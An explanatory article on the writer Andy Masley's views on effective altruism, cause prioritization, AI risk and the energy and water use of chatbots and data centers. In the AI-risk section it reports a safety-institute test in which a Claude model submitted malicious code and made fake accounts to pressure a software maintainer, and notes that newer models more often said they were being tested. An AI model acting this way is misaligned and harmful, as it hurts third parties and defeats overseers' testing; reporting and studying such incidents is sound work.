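# Andy Masley on effective altruism, AI risk and the environmental cost of AI

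## Masley's work and the effective altruist way of choosing causes

Andy Masley is an American writer on artificial intelligence, ethics and public policy who lives in Washington DC. Masley thinks that chatbots and the data centers that run them do far less environmental harm than most people believe, and also that advanced AI could endanger civilization, two views that people seldom hold together. In the first sentence of a 2026 post, Masley mentions both being known publicly for "pushing back against misconceptions about data centers" and being seriously worried about what more powerful systems might do.

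The two are connected by a habit of comparing the size of a problem with that of other problems the same effort could address. Masley learned much of that habit from effective altruism (EA), the project of using evidence and reason to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and the movement around that project.

### Career and funding

Masley grew up in Webster, Massachusetts, double-majored in philosophy and physics at Clark University in nearby Worcester, and then taught high school physics for seven years. Masley then ran EA DC, the EA network in Washington, for four years, speaking for EA to the public and connecting new members with one another and with job openings.

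Masley became known for writing that he began as a sideline. According to Pirate Wires (2025), a technology news outlet, he noticed in January 2025 that whenever someone at a party mentioned using ChatGPT, they were rebuked about the climate. He wrote out the arithmetic largely to have it ready for the next time. His newsletter, then titled The Weird Turn Pro, grew from almost no subscribers to 5,200 by that December.

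Masley began writing full-time around the turn of 2026. In November 2025 Masley's personal website still listed the EA DC job, but by the end of April 2026 Masley was describing the newsletter as full-time work. Older interviews, such as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI's Energy & Water Demands*, introduce Masley as the director of EA DC, and many articles still do. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, Mounk (2026) gives Masley's current role as independent writer and researcher.

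Masley's grant comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of EA causes. It pays for "one year of writing and communications work made publicly available" on AI, public policy and other topics. Masley is not an employee of the funder, does not speak for it, and reports no obligation to write from any specific perspective. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, however, Masley describes it as a grant "to write from a generally EA perspective". The grant's stated purpose does not mention a perspective, so the forum wording probably describes Masley's own leanings rather than a condition of the grant. Still, readers may want to bear in mind that Masley and the funder are both close to EA.

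### Effective altruism and its three tests

The moral starting point of EA is a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. A toddler is drowning in a shallow pond beside the road, and a passer-by could easily pull the child out. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must. Singer argues that we have the same duty to relieve suffering on the other side of the world, if we can. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, calls this step morally radical and traces EA's characteristic advice back to it. The essay is right that the step is important, because people who accept it and have some money or a career to give need a way to choose among all the world's problems.

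Effective altruists call the choosing cause prioritization: deciding which problems to work on by comparing how much good the same effort would do on each. They usually apply three tests. Scale is how big the problem is. Neglectedness is how few resources it gets, which matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to pick up the easiest gains. Tractability is how far extra effort would help. Written as ratios, the three multiply into the quantity that a donor wants to know:

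good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Effective altruists compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. If one problem already gets $10 billion a year and another gets $10 million, an extra million dollars adds 0.01% to the first budget and 10% to the second. A very large problem can therefore rank as a poor place for the next dollar.

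The chosen causes change over time, and effective altruists argue about them. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, lists the current causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work on the movement itself. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, machines that can do most or all of what the human mind can do.) The post describes the movement as intellectually adrift and proposes a longer list that includes causes such as preserving democracy through the arrival of AGI.

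### Alcohol as a worked example

Alcohol is not on either list, although Masley thinks it is terrible. In *Alcohol is so bad for society that you should probably stop*, Masley concedes that the average drinker comes to little harm, but objects to drinking because of its effect on other people. Masley argues that everyone who drinks helps to keep drinking normal and to pay for an industry that sells 60% of its product to the heaviest tenth of drinkers, who average 74 drinks a week. Masley gave up alcohol for this reason and urges others to do the same or to support higher alcohol taxes, but does not want a ban.

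Another member copied the post to the EA Forum, where Masley commented that harm from alcohol does not qualify as a high-impact cause for effective altruists because it "isn't especially tractable or neglected and there are much bigger problems."

Alcohol would rank high as a cause if scale were the only criterion. Masley attributes 5.1% of the global burden of disease to it, measured in healthy years lost to illness and early death. COVID-19 accounted for 7.4% in 2021, its worst year. Between 100,000 and 140,000 Americans die of alcohol each year, two to three times as many as die by gunshot.

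The case for working on alcohol begins to weaken on neglectedness. Governments already tax and license alcohol, and researchers have studied how to reduce drinking for decades. One commenter on the forum copy pointed out that Open Philanthropy, which now funds Masley, had also given $15 million in 2022 and $10 million in 2024 to Reset Alcohol, a campaign for alcohol taxes that reportedly helped bring one about in Sri Lanka.

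Tractability depends on the method. A 2015 study that Masley cites estimated that a tax raising prices by 10% would save 2,000 to 6,000 American lives a year, or 1% to 6% of the deaths. Changing social norms looks harder. Another forum commenter argued that a taboo rarely takes hold when most people enjoy something and cannot easily see the harm it does, and that Prohibition did not create a lasting taboo.

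Open Philanthropy's grants also show a weakness in judging broad causes as a whole. Alcohol policy may fail the tests even if a campaign for a single alcohol tax, in a country where nobody else is campaigning, passes them. Masley's comment is a fair judgment of the broad cause, but it does not rule out such a campaign.

It also does not contradict the original post, because a person can have good reason to stop drinking and still think that fighting alcohol would be a poor use of a career. One forum reader worried that people would miss this distinction, since those who see such a title on the EA Forum tend to assume that the recommendation has passed the three tests. Masley draws a related distinction in the posts on chatbots, between whether something has an environmental cost and whether that cost deserves attention.

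Readers have disputed a calculation in the post. Masley wrote that one person dies of alcohol each year for every 1,900 people who drink. He divided 1,900 by 50 years of drinking, from age 20 to 70, to get one death for every 38 regular drinkers. A reader objected that "1/38 every year" misinterprets the data. On the forum, Masley reported the objection as a mistake that someone had found, but he stood by the broader claims. The calculation was still in the newsletter's version in late October 2026.

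The division is correct, and the objection as worded rests on a misreading, because one in 38 is the lifetime risk, not the yearly one. With a steady yearly risk of 1 in 1,900, the chance of dying of alcohol within 50 years is 1 − (1 − 1/1,900)^50, or about 2.6%, which is one in 38 or 39. The yearly rate is believable, if a little low. With 100,000 deaths a year, it implies 190 million American drinkers; 140,000 deaths among the same number of people would raise the lifetime risk to one in 27.

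Masley describes the 38 drinkers as each casting a vote for the alcohol industry, and does not want to be one of so few voters behind a death. This use of the number is a problem because one in 38 is an average over people with very different risks. Suppose, for illustration, that nine tenths of the deaths fall on the heaviest tenth of drinkers. Their lifetime risk would then be about 24%, and everyone else's about 0.3%. A light drinker who stops saves a thirty-eighth of a life only if heavy drinkers somewhere cut down in response. A reader of the newsletter doubted that they would, on the grounds that people who read Masley don't influence the drunks in the local park.

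Masley's evidence for such influence is a study of American households that moved between states. The new environment explained about two thirds of the difference in how much alcohol people bought. A state's environment includes its prices, shops and laws as well as its customs, so the finding is little evidence of how much one abstaining friend's example matters. Cause prioritization requires estimates of the change an action brings about, which the tax estimate provides and the one in 38 figure does not.

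Masley has corrected other figures in the post. The forum copy said hangovers cost the American economy $220 billion a year. A commenter there doubted this, noting that a Dutch estimate scaled to the size of the US economy would be roughly $60 billion. The current newsletter version gives about $77 billion, a figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Masley also pays $300 to anyone who finds a significant factual error that undermines a post's core claim.

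### Masley on effective altruism itself

Masley came to EA's ideas through Singer in 2009 and to the movement through another moral philosopher, Derek Parfit, in 2013. Masley regards EA as "one philosophical view among many", alongside political liberalism and a naturalism drawn from Peirce, Quine and Dennett. An earlier list of Masley's guiding ideas included the belief that there are many good ways to live, the liberal aim of keeping peace between them, and a call for society to focus much more on reducing extreme suffering. Masley admitted that the third is in tension with the first two. Ranking causes raises the same difficulty, since it means comparing very different goods on one scale.

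Masley asks readers who want to support the newsletter to give elsewhere, and recommends two funds: the Top Charities Fund of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the Impact Fund of FarmKind, which raises money for farmed animals. In November 2025 Masley called the GiveWell fund the best single place to give for saving human lives, and recommended the EA Animal Welfare Fund for helping animals. GiveWell now steers donors to its All Grants Fund instead, which can also pay for pilot programs and research. *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, published by GiveWell, argues that this flexibility matters more as GiveWell's grants grow. GiveWell aims to commit at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032. Donors who prefer programs with a long record still have reason to follow Masley. Neither of the two funds Masley now recommends pays for AI safety.

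In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) asks readers to treat EA as a set of ideas, as they would treat Quine's philosophy or the economics of markets. Someone can be enthusiastic about markets without vouching for every other enthusiast. Masley grants that some criticisms of EA's people, organizations and ideas are valid and important, but thinks much of the public argument is about a caricature of EA.

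The post appeared in October 2026, when the argument over EA had become heated. A month earlier Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had called EA a dangerous cult and blamed it for Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive whom a US jury convicted of fraud. Torres also warned that the stock market listing of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, would send EA billions of dollars more. Masley's separation of ideas from people is a good answer to guilt by association, since a fraud committed by an effective altruist does not make malaria nets less effective. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the ideas encouraged such conduct. It is also slightly inconsistent with his four years of paid work building an EA community.

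Masley does criticize the EA community, saying that its circles can be insular and that its members, Masley included, may pick up beliefs because those beliefs bring status. But Masley also considers the community honest, saying that effective altruists very rarely make claims about AI that they know to be false, and that the guides to global problems by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization, are among the best writing on their subjects. Masley offers this praise as an insider and doesn't support it with comparisons to other movements. Nearly all of Masley's writing on EA is in the newsletter, including a series called "What I get out of effective altruism"; the EA Forum profile holds only comments. Masley and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog also discussed the merits and faults of EA in a video conversation, *Chatting With Andy Masley About EA, Animal Welfare*.

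### AI safety, training and inference

AI safety is the work of finding out whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and trying to prevent one. Masley divides this work into three questions: whether the risks are real, whether anyone can know, and what, if anything, people can do about them. A researcher who showed there was nothing to fear would also be doing AI safety under this definition.

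The three tests are much harder to apply to AI risk than to alcohol. Nobody can count the deaths from a catastrophe that has not happened, so the case for its scale rests on arguments about what advanced AI would be like. The subject has also become less neglected in Masley's own experience. People sneered at Masley for worrying about AI in 2016, but in 2025 a panelist asked whether EA was just jumping on the AI bandwagon. Masley still ranks AI risk far above AI's environmental cost, the subject that built the newsletter's audience. The environmental posts will continue because Masley has become a significant voice in that debate, but they will make up a smaller share of the output because Masley thinks broader questions about AI "ultimately matter incredibly more".

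Both subjects depend on a distinction between two stages in the life of an AI model. One is training, in which computers process an enormous amount of text and adjust the model until it has picked up the patterns. Training a leading model takes around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026).

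Inference is running the finished model to answer users. By Ostrovsky's figures, one chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, so a single training run takes about as many as a trillion replies. A user's question triggers only inference, whereas most of the dangerous capabilities that worry Masley first appear in training.

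## Masley's case for taking advanced AI seriously

Masley sets out the reasons for worrying about AI in a post from about the end of August 2026 that is mostly about data centers. Masley calls the argument "the basic effective altruist story" and does not present it as original. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence came from physical processes. Evolution produced it without any magic ingredient, so machines could in principle have it too.
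2. AGI is possible, and even likely, within Masley's lifetime.
3. Human intelligence has been the main force reshaping the planet for about 10,000 years.
4. A sudden and massive increase in the amount of intelligence could therefore make the world at least as strange to us as ours would be to a medieval peasant, and we might not be able to control the result.
5. We should find out now whether we can say anything useful about the dangers.

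### Whether machines can think

Masley thinks humans prove that a machine can be intelligent, because humans are intelligent biological machines. The idea of machines that outthink us should then sound as ordinary as the idea of machines that outlift us. People who believe that the mind is more than a physical process will disagree, but the rest of the argument requires only that a machine could match human abilities. A crane lifts without muscles, and an AI that could plan and write software as well as people do would change the world whether or not it had any inner experience.

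A different objection is that present-day AI is dangerous because it is stupid. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the classic case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), arguing that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, with no grasp of what the words mean. Such a model repeats the prejudices in that text, and people mistake its fluency for understanding. Critics in this tradition often add that both AI's boosters and the people who fear extinction overestimate how capable AI is or could become.

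Masley agrees that the boosters and the worriers share this belief, but thinks it is correct. In Masley's view, the criticisms in the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" do not fit current models, and the theory behind them has had to be made more and more complicated to save it. Masley mentions in passing that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. This is good evidence for Masley's view, since the order would be hard to explain if the models could only parrot text.

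A model can be good at breaking into computers and still be biased or confidently wrong. Masley's reply works against the claim that AI is too stupid to be dangerous in other ways, but it doesn't rule out the harms that Bender, Gebru and colleagues described. It also doesn't show that current methods lead to AGI. Masley doesn't claim to know whether they do, or whether AGI will take further breakthroughs and several more decades.

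### Two spans of 80 years

Masley makes a historical comparison rather than predicting a date for AGI. A person could have lived to see both the start of the American Civil War in 1861 and the atomic bomb in 1945. About as much time separates 2026 from 1946, when the public first learned of ENIAC, the first programmable electronic general-purpose computer. Masley finds it hard to see how another 80 years of progress wouldn't produce AGI, even if the current approach falls short.

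The comparison shows that technology can change within one lifetime beyond anything people imagined at the start of it, which is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses AGI because it sounds like science fiction. But Masley picked two periods that ended dramatically, so the comparison can't show that AGI will arrive on schedule. By contrast, physicists have worked on fusion power for most of the time since ENIAC without producing a plant that supplies a city.

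An average over 80 years also hides how unevenly AI has advanced. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, dates the current era from 2012 and attributes most of the progress since then to computing power. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in training runs doubled every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000 over 16 doublings. 80 years is far too cautious if growth like that continues, and the years since ENIAC are a poor guide to future progress if it stops.

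The comparison also does not establish Masley's claim that AGI is likely within his lifetime, because it looks eighty years ahead from 2026, and few of today's adults will be alive in 2106. Later in the post, Masley extends the horizon to 100 years. Yet in the interview with Mounk, he recalls expecting AI to be "one of the main problems of the 2020s and 2030s", which sounds much more urgent.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI far sooner. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg thinks the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 is over 50%, and provisionally puts it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The two forecasts may not be about the same thing, since by AGI Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive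 abilities.

Masley's own definition is similarly loose, because a machine that does most of what a mind can do might arrive years before one that does all of it. Masley replies that a fuzzy concept can still matter enormously. People in 1700 could have sensibly discussed machines that did the work of farmers and horses without being able to say when an industrial revolution would begin or what would count as one. This is a good reason to think about AGI, but someone choosing what to work on also needs some idea of when it will arrive. Training a new generation of researchers makes sense if AGI is 30 years away but is nearly useless if it is two years away.

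### From intelligence to upheaval

Some people would object that societies, not clever individuals, reshaped the planet. Masley accepts this but answers that AIs can communicate too, so they could form collectives and markets or even imitate whole societies. Large numbers of AIs are plausible because training a leading model takes so much more computation than running it that a company with the hardware to train one can also run a great many copies. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, from Cold Takes, a blog Masley recommends, likewise holds that the danger does not depend on any AI being superintelligent.

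In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will arrive at the pace that people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

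Masley's favorite analogy, the Industrial Revolution, fits gradual change better than sudden upheaval. Masley describes it as the main story on Earth for the past 250 years, and for much of that time factories, railways and laws were catching up with inventions. The analogy supports a very large change, but leaves open whether it would take five years or a hundred.

Slow adoption would give governments time to prepare for changes in work and business. It would offer less protection against attackers, who can use AI to break into hospitals or ministries before those institutions have reorganized.

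### Four ways it could go wrong

Masley names four main risks:

- **Malicious use.** People could use AI as a weapon. Masley suggests that commanding "swarms of hundreds of thousands of genius agents" might be like having nuclear weapons.
- **Gradual loss of understanding and control.** AI processes could come to govern more and more of life, much as markets do now, until people were at the mercy of systems they could barely follow.
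- **Concentration of power.** AI could help a small group set up a totalitarian world government and make it permanent.
- **AIs with their own goals.** AIs could override human aims and rearrange the world in a way that kills us, with no more malice than builders have toward ants.

A reader can dismiss one of these risks and still take the others seriously. Malicious use requires only capable tools and someone willing to misuse them, while the danger from AIs with their own goals depends on how training shapes a model. Masley says each risk could be anywhere from impossible to almost certain, depending on questions of science, philosophy and economics that informed people disagree about.

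Masley treats an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, as possible, but the list does not rely on one. He and Bentham's Bulldog discussed that risk and misalignment (AIs pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in *Chatting With Andy Masley About EA, Animal Welfare*.

Masley also recommends essays by a sceptic, 1a3orn, especially *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. According to Gyges in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, that essay shows that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is catchy than because any particular argument persuades them, and that having many arguments is not a merit in itself.

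FOOM is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI that improves itself until, within weeks or hours, it is far smarter than anything else. He and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it from 2008, and 1a3orn's essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores their predictions by whose followers the next 15 years would have surprised more. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before digital copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, that improvements would spread between projects, and that computing power would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. 1a3orn concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall.

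This counts against stories in which a single AI in a basement overtakes humanity, but Masley's case holds up fairly well. AIs that trade and form societies are closer to Hanson's picture of a whole economy of machines and their owners improving together.

Gyges is also reassured that training is expensive, since only about five companies do frontier research and outsiders know where to look. Gyges admits that more efficient methods would weaken this point. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Gyges's essay estimated that the human brain learns what it knows with at most 10^24 calculations over 30 years. That is about a hundredth of the figure Ostrovsky gives for a leading model. If the brain is a machine, as Masley says, then training AI with far fewer calculations is possible too.

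Gyges also argues that human values have turned out to be fairly easy to convey to a language model, so developers have largely solved an old problem. A test in July 2026 shows why that may not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

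The model evidently had the relevant value available but did not act on it. The testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet, and the institute reports no resulting harm. The incident is evidence that a model may pursue a task by means its developer would forbid. It is much weaker evidence that models form lasting goals of their own, which Masley's comparison with ants requires. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

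### The charge of hype

Many people on the left dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps to sell it. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports this view and rejects it, calling for organized labor and state regulation to confront the dangers together. Groups backed by OpenAI affiliates and by Anthropic promote competing ideas of "safety" in US politics. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* describes these ideas as more marketing than principle and urges campaigners to fight corporate concentration of wealth and power instead, a concern that overlaps with one of Masley's four risks.

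The hype theory is wrong about where the worry came from. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts recalls about twenty people in the South Bay, near San Francisco, who were already worried about AI risk in 2009. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. One commenter on the post replied that executives could still be using the idea for hype without having invented it, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful.

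The commenter's point is a valid reason to discount what executives say about their own technology, including the forecasts by Hassabis and Legg, but Masley's five steps do not rely on what executives say. Masley concedes that social and financial incentives may distort the thinking of many people who believe in AI risk, but he does not consider that a reason to avoid the question.

### Three questions and a missing number

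Masley's three questions about AI risk correspond only partly to the three tests of a cause. Whether the risks are real is mostly a question of scale, and what anyone can do about them is a question of tractability. Whether we can know has no counterpart among the tests, which can be applied only if someone can estimate the size of a problem. Masley admits that speculation about AGI may be as useless as hunter-gatherers' guesses about farming, but wants to look for "handholds" anyway. None of the questions covers neglectedness, and Masley's post does not compare the money or staff now devoted to AI risk with what other causes get.

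Masley also does not give a probability, and the ranking depends on one. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people in the next 100 years, the expected toll is 8 million deaths, or 80,000 a year, which is fewer than alcohol causes in the United States. If the chance is 5%, the expected toll is 4 million a year. Counting future generations would raise both figures, but the second would still be fifty times the first.

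Other people do give numbers. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* describes a 2016 survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* puts the chance of doom at 2% to 20%, a range it calls very low by the standards of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. It also classes any argument that moves from the power of AGI to the unpredictability of powerful systems as weak, and Masley's fourth step is close to that argument.

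Dung makes a version of the case that is more open to challenge in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, arguing from four premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One premise is that it will be practically possible to build AI capable of this by then. Another is that someone will build it if they can, because of competition and poor coordination. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, gets about 41% for all four together. At 50% each, the result is about 6%.

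Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that AI safety has no standard argument for its critics to answer. They have an interest in the matter, since they wrote for their own company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The steps in Masley's argument are short enough to answer one at a time, but they mostly describe what could happen, and Masley does not say what evidence would lower the estimate of the risk. Such evidence could include several years of much larger training runs with little gain in ability, which would weaken the expectation of AGI within a lifetime.

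## How Masley ranks the environmental cost of AI

In his climate posts, Masley applies cause prioritization to a problem that is easier to quantify than AI risk, since engineers can estimate how much energy a chatbot uses but nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. He considers what someone who wants to cut emissions should do first, and he ranks giving up chatbots near the bottom.

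### Rules for comparing emissions

In his January 2025 post *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley accepted the popular statistic that a ChatGPT question uses ten times as much energy as a Google search, but he objected to the comparison. A digital clock draws a million times as much power as an analog watch, and nobody worries about clocks, because both use a negligible share of a household's energy. He argued that a prompt should instead be compared with all of a person's emissions.

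Large totals can also mislead if they aren't divided by the number of users. Critics said that ChatGPT used as much energy as 20,000 American households. At the time it answered about a billion messages a day, so the energy one household uses in a day was enough for about 50,000 messages. Masley points out that without this division, a private jet owner could defend the jet by saying that Google emits far more.

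Masley also weighs emissions against usefulness. The average children's hospital, according to Masley, emits more per day than the average cruise ship, but closing the hospital first would be absurd. Masley admits that the case for chatbots depends on their being at least a little useful. In the same post, Masley advises against AI video on environmental grounds, because making it seems to take much more energy.

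In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley argues that chatbots' share of emissions stays the same when everyone's use is added together, even though the amount grows. If chatbots cause a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they cause about a hundred-thousandth of everyone's. This is his answer to the many people who reply that small amounts add up. His argument is correct for the prompts people type, but it leaves out the recommendation systems and company software that run without anyone typing a prompt, so we can't use it to work out AI's total emissions.

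The last rule is to direct a movement's limited attention where it will do the most good. In *Replies to criticisms of my posts on ChatGPT & the environment*, Masley imagines three people who each spend a year trying to help the climate. Kate joins a committee of 500 that keeps a nuclear power plant open for another ten years, and her share of the CO2 savings is 70,000 tonnes. Bob goes vegan and saves 0.4 tonnes. Freddy stops sending ChatGPT 300 prompts a day and saves 0.2 tonnes.

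The example gives the committee full credit for the plant, which might have stayed open anyway. Even if the committee had only a one in a thousand chance of being the reason it stayed open, Kate's expected saving would be 70 tonnes, or 350 times Freddy's. Masley's later estimates would also put Freddy's saving lower, at about 0.03 tonnes.

### The sum for one prompt

Masley's cheat sheet for *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* estimates that answering an average prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of energy. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a microwave uses 0.3 Wh in about a second. The estimate includes cooling and the power that chips draw while idle.

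For emissions, Masley adds the cost of training the model, making the chips and sending the answer to the user, and allows for data centers' electricity being 48% more carbon-intensive than average. The total is 0.28 g of CO2 per prompt, roughly 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. The rest of the sum is short:

- daily emissions: 150,000 × 0.28 g = 42 kg, or about 15 tonnes a year
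- 1,000 prompts: 1,000 × 0.28 g = 280 g
- share of the day's emissions: 280 g ÷ 42,000 g = 0.67%

Masley rounds this up to 1%, which makes chatbots look slightly worse than the estimate implies. Reading a thousand replies of 100 words each would take six and a half hours, and driving for that long would emit far more.

The result for water is similar. Masley estimates that a prompt uses about 2 mL, mostly at the power plants that supply the electricity. The average American's daily water footprint is 1,600 liters, equal to 800,000 prompts. Only about 0.3 mL per prompt is used in the data center. Masley writes in the cheat sheet that a person's daily footprint is 300,000 times this smaller amount, but his own figures give more than five million times, so the error understates his case.

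AI companies disclose too little for anyone to check these estimates properly. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, agrees with Masley that discouraging people from using chatbots makes little sense, and recommends insulating homes instead. But Gilbert thinks governments may need to make AI companies report their electricity use, water use and power sources, because outsiders now depend on occasional voluntary disclosures and modeling.

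Masley replies that people who call ChatGPT uniquely harmful are guessing too. This is a fair answer to them, but it doesn't justify the cheat sheet's description of the numbers as "completely clear and final", especially since Masley elsewhere calls the data "pretty shockingly murky".

The size of the margin is a better defense. Masley reckons that the average ChatGPT user sends 2.5 prompts a day. Each prompt would have to emit 168 g, 600 times the estimate, for them to make up 1% of an American's emissions. The highest figure Masley discusses is 140 Wh for a 100-word email, which The Washington Post attributed to the researcher Shaolei Ren. Masley doubts it because a whole server would have to work on one request for about 50 seconds. Even if it were right, 2.5 such prompts a day would make up about a third of 1% of an American's emissions on the average US electricity mix.

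### How the estimates have changed

In January 2025, Masley assumed an upper bound of 3 Wh per prompt. Newer estimates were about a tenth of that, and he added a note to the original post saying so.

In another revision, recorded in his public log of errors in the ChatGPT posts, Masley raised his estimate of the training energy per prompt. Training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took about 50 gigawatt-hours. Masley first spread this over 200 billion prompts, which gives 0.25 Wh each, but later decided that ChatGPT users had probably sent GPT-4 only about 50 billion, which gives 1 Wh each.

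Masley judged that including training changed little, since it raised the energy per prompt from 3 Wh to 4 Wh. Training matters more if a prompt takes only 0.3 Wh, the newer figure, because training would then use over three times as much energy as answering. On the average US electricity mix, 1 Wh causes about 0.39 g of CO2, more than the 0.28 g that is supposed to cover all of a prompt's emissions. The 0.28 g figure must therefore assume much less training energy per prompt, which is reasonable only for a model that answers many more prompts than GPT-4 did. Adding the full 0.39 g would bring 1,000 prompts to 1.6% of a day's emissions, so the conclusion still holds.

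The log also records that Masley grew less sure how much water a prompt uses, for which he then used a range of 10 to 50 mL. He removed a claim that an hour of hard thinking uses as much energy as 200 ChatGPT searches.

Masley's most recent range is less favorable to chatbots. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a July 2026 podcast from the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he says 200 to 1,000 prompts would raise a person's emissions or water use by 1%. The lower number implies about 2 g of CO2 per prompt, over seven times the cheat sheet's estimate. At that rate, the average user's 2.5 prompts a day would still add about 0.01% to their emissions.

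The $300 bounty on errors gives readers a reason to check this work, but its terms are narrow. Masley judges each claim by what people knew when it was made, excludes mistakes already noted in a post, and rejects disputes over what counts as "using" water. Some studies count the water that evaporates from lakes behind hydroelectric dams, which can change an estimate greatly. Masley also decides who gets paid, so the bounty does not replace an independent review.

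### The error in *Empire of AI*

Masley's best-known correction was to *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's critical history of OpenAI. Hao wrote that a proposed Google data center in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than one thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. Masley calculated from the figures in the book's notes that this would mean each resident used about 0.2 liters a day, though an adult needs at least two liters for drinking alone.

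The error came from a mix-up of units. Google had told the Chilean government that the center could draw 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. Hao divided this by the town's consumption, 5,097,946, as if that figure were in liters, and got 1,045. The figure was in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters, so the true ratio was 1.045. Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a government document that said "liters", took responsibility for not having checked whether the number made sense, and thanked Masley. Undark (2025) republished a WIRED report on the exchange.

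Some accounts put the book's error at a factor of 1,000, and others, such as the podcast Chain of Thought, at a factor of 4,500. The larger number includes Masley's second objection, that 169 liters a second is the most the center could ever draw and that a Google site in Oregon with the same limit uses only about a fifth of it. On that basis, the Chilean center would use about 0.22 times as much water as the town, and 1,000 divided by 0.22 is roughly 4,500.

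Hao corrected the unit but kept the maximum, and now writes that the center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Hao argues that scientists have not agreed on a discount, and that companies sometimes ask for more water after building. Amazon, for example, asked to raise the water limit at three data centers in Aragon, Spain, by 48%.

Only the factor of 1,000 is a clear error. The rest depends on how closely a center in Chile would have resembled one in Oregon, and a single site is weak evidence for that. Still, a center would have to run at its limit all year to use the amount Hao describes, and giving both figures would have served readers better.

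Hao also changed a sentence saying that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study behind it gave that range for withdrawal, which includes water that power plants take from a river and put back. Its estimate for consumption, meaning water lost to evaporation, was about a tenth as large. Masley praised Hao's response but still disagreed with some of the presentation.

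Masley has made unit mistakes too. In his replies to critics, he writes that a 10-kilowatt server uses 2.7 to 5.4 kilowatt-hours in a second or two. The correct unit is watt-hours, so this figure is also off by a factor of 1,000, although his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Local grids and total demand

A data center can strain the grid for people who live nearby even if it uses little electricity per user. Masley compares one to a stadium, which puts more strain on the grid than a coffee shop because it serves many more people at once. Gilbert gives two examples of this strain. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders that, because of demand from data centers, no new grid connections would be available in three west London boroughs for 13 years. A year later the ammunition maker Nammo said it could not expand a Norwegian plant to supply Ukraine because a data center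 serving TikTok had taken the area's spare electricity.

AI data centers can cause the same shortages, though neither case was about chatbots. Masley weighs local harm against benefits such as tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. By Masley's figures, they pay the county about $1.3 billion a year in tax and use roughly 10% of its water and 3% of its land. That may be a good trade for Loudoun, but tax revenue would not have helped a London housebuilder who couldn't get a connection.

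Similarly, a national figure can hide a local shortage. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes Masley's estimate that all US data centers consumed about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023. Masley accepts that data centers take a large fraction of the regional supply in a few places.

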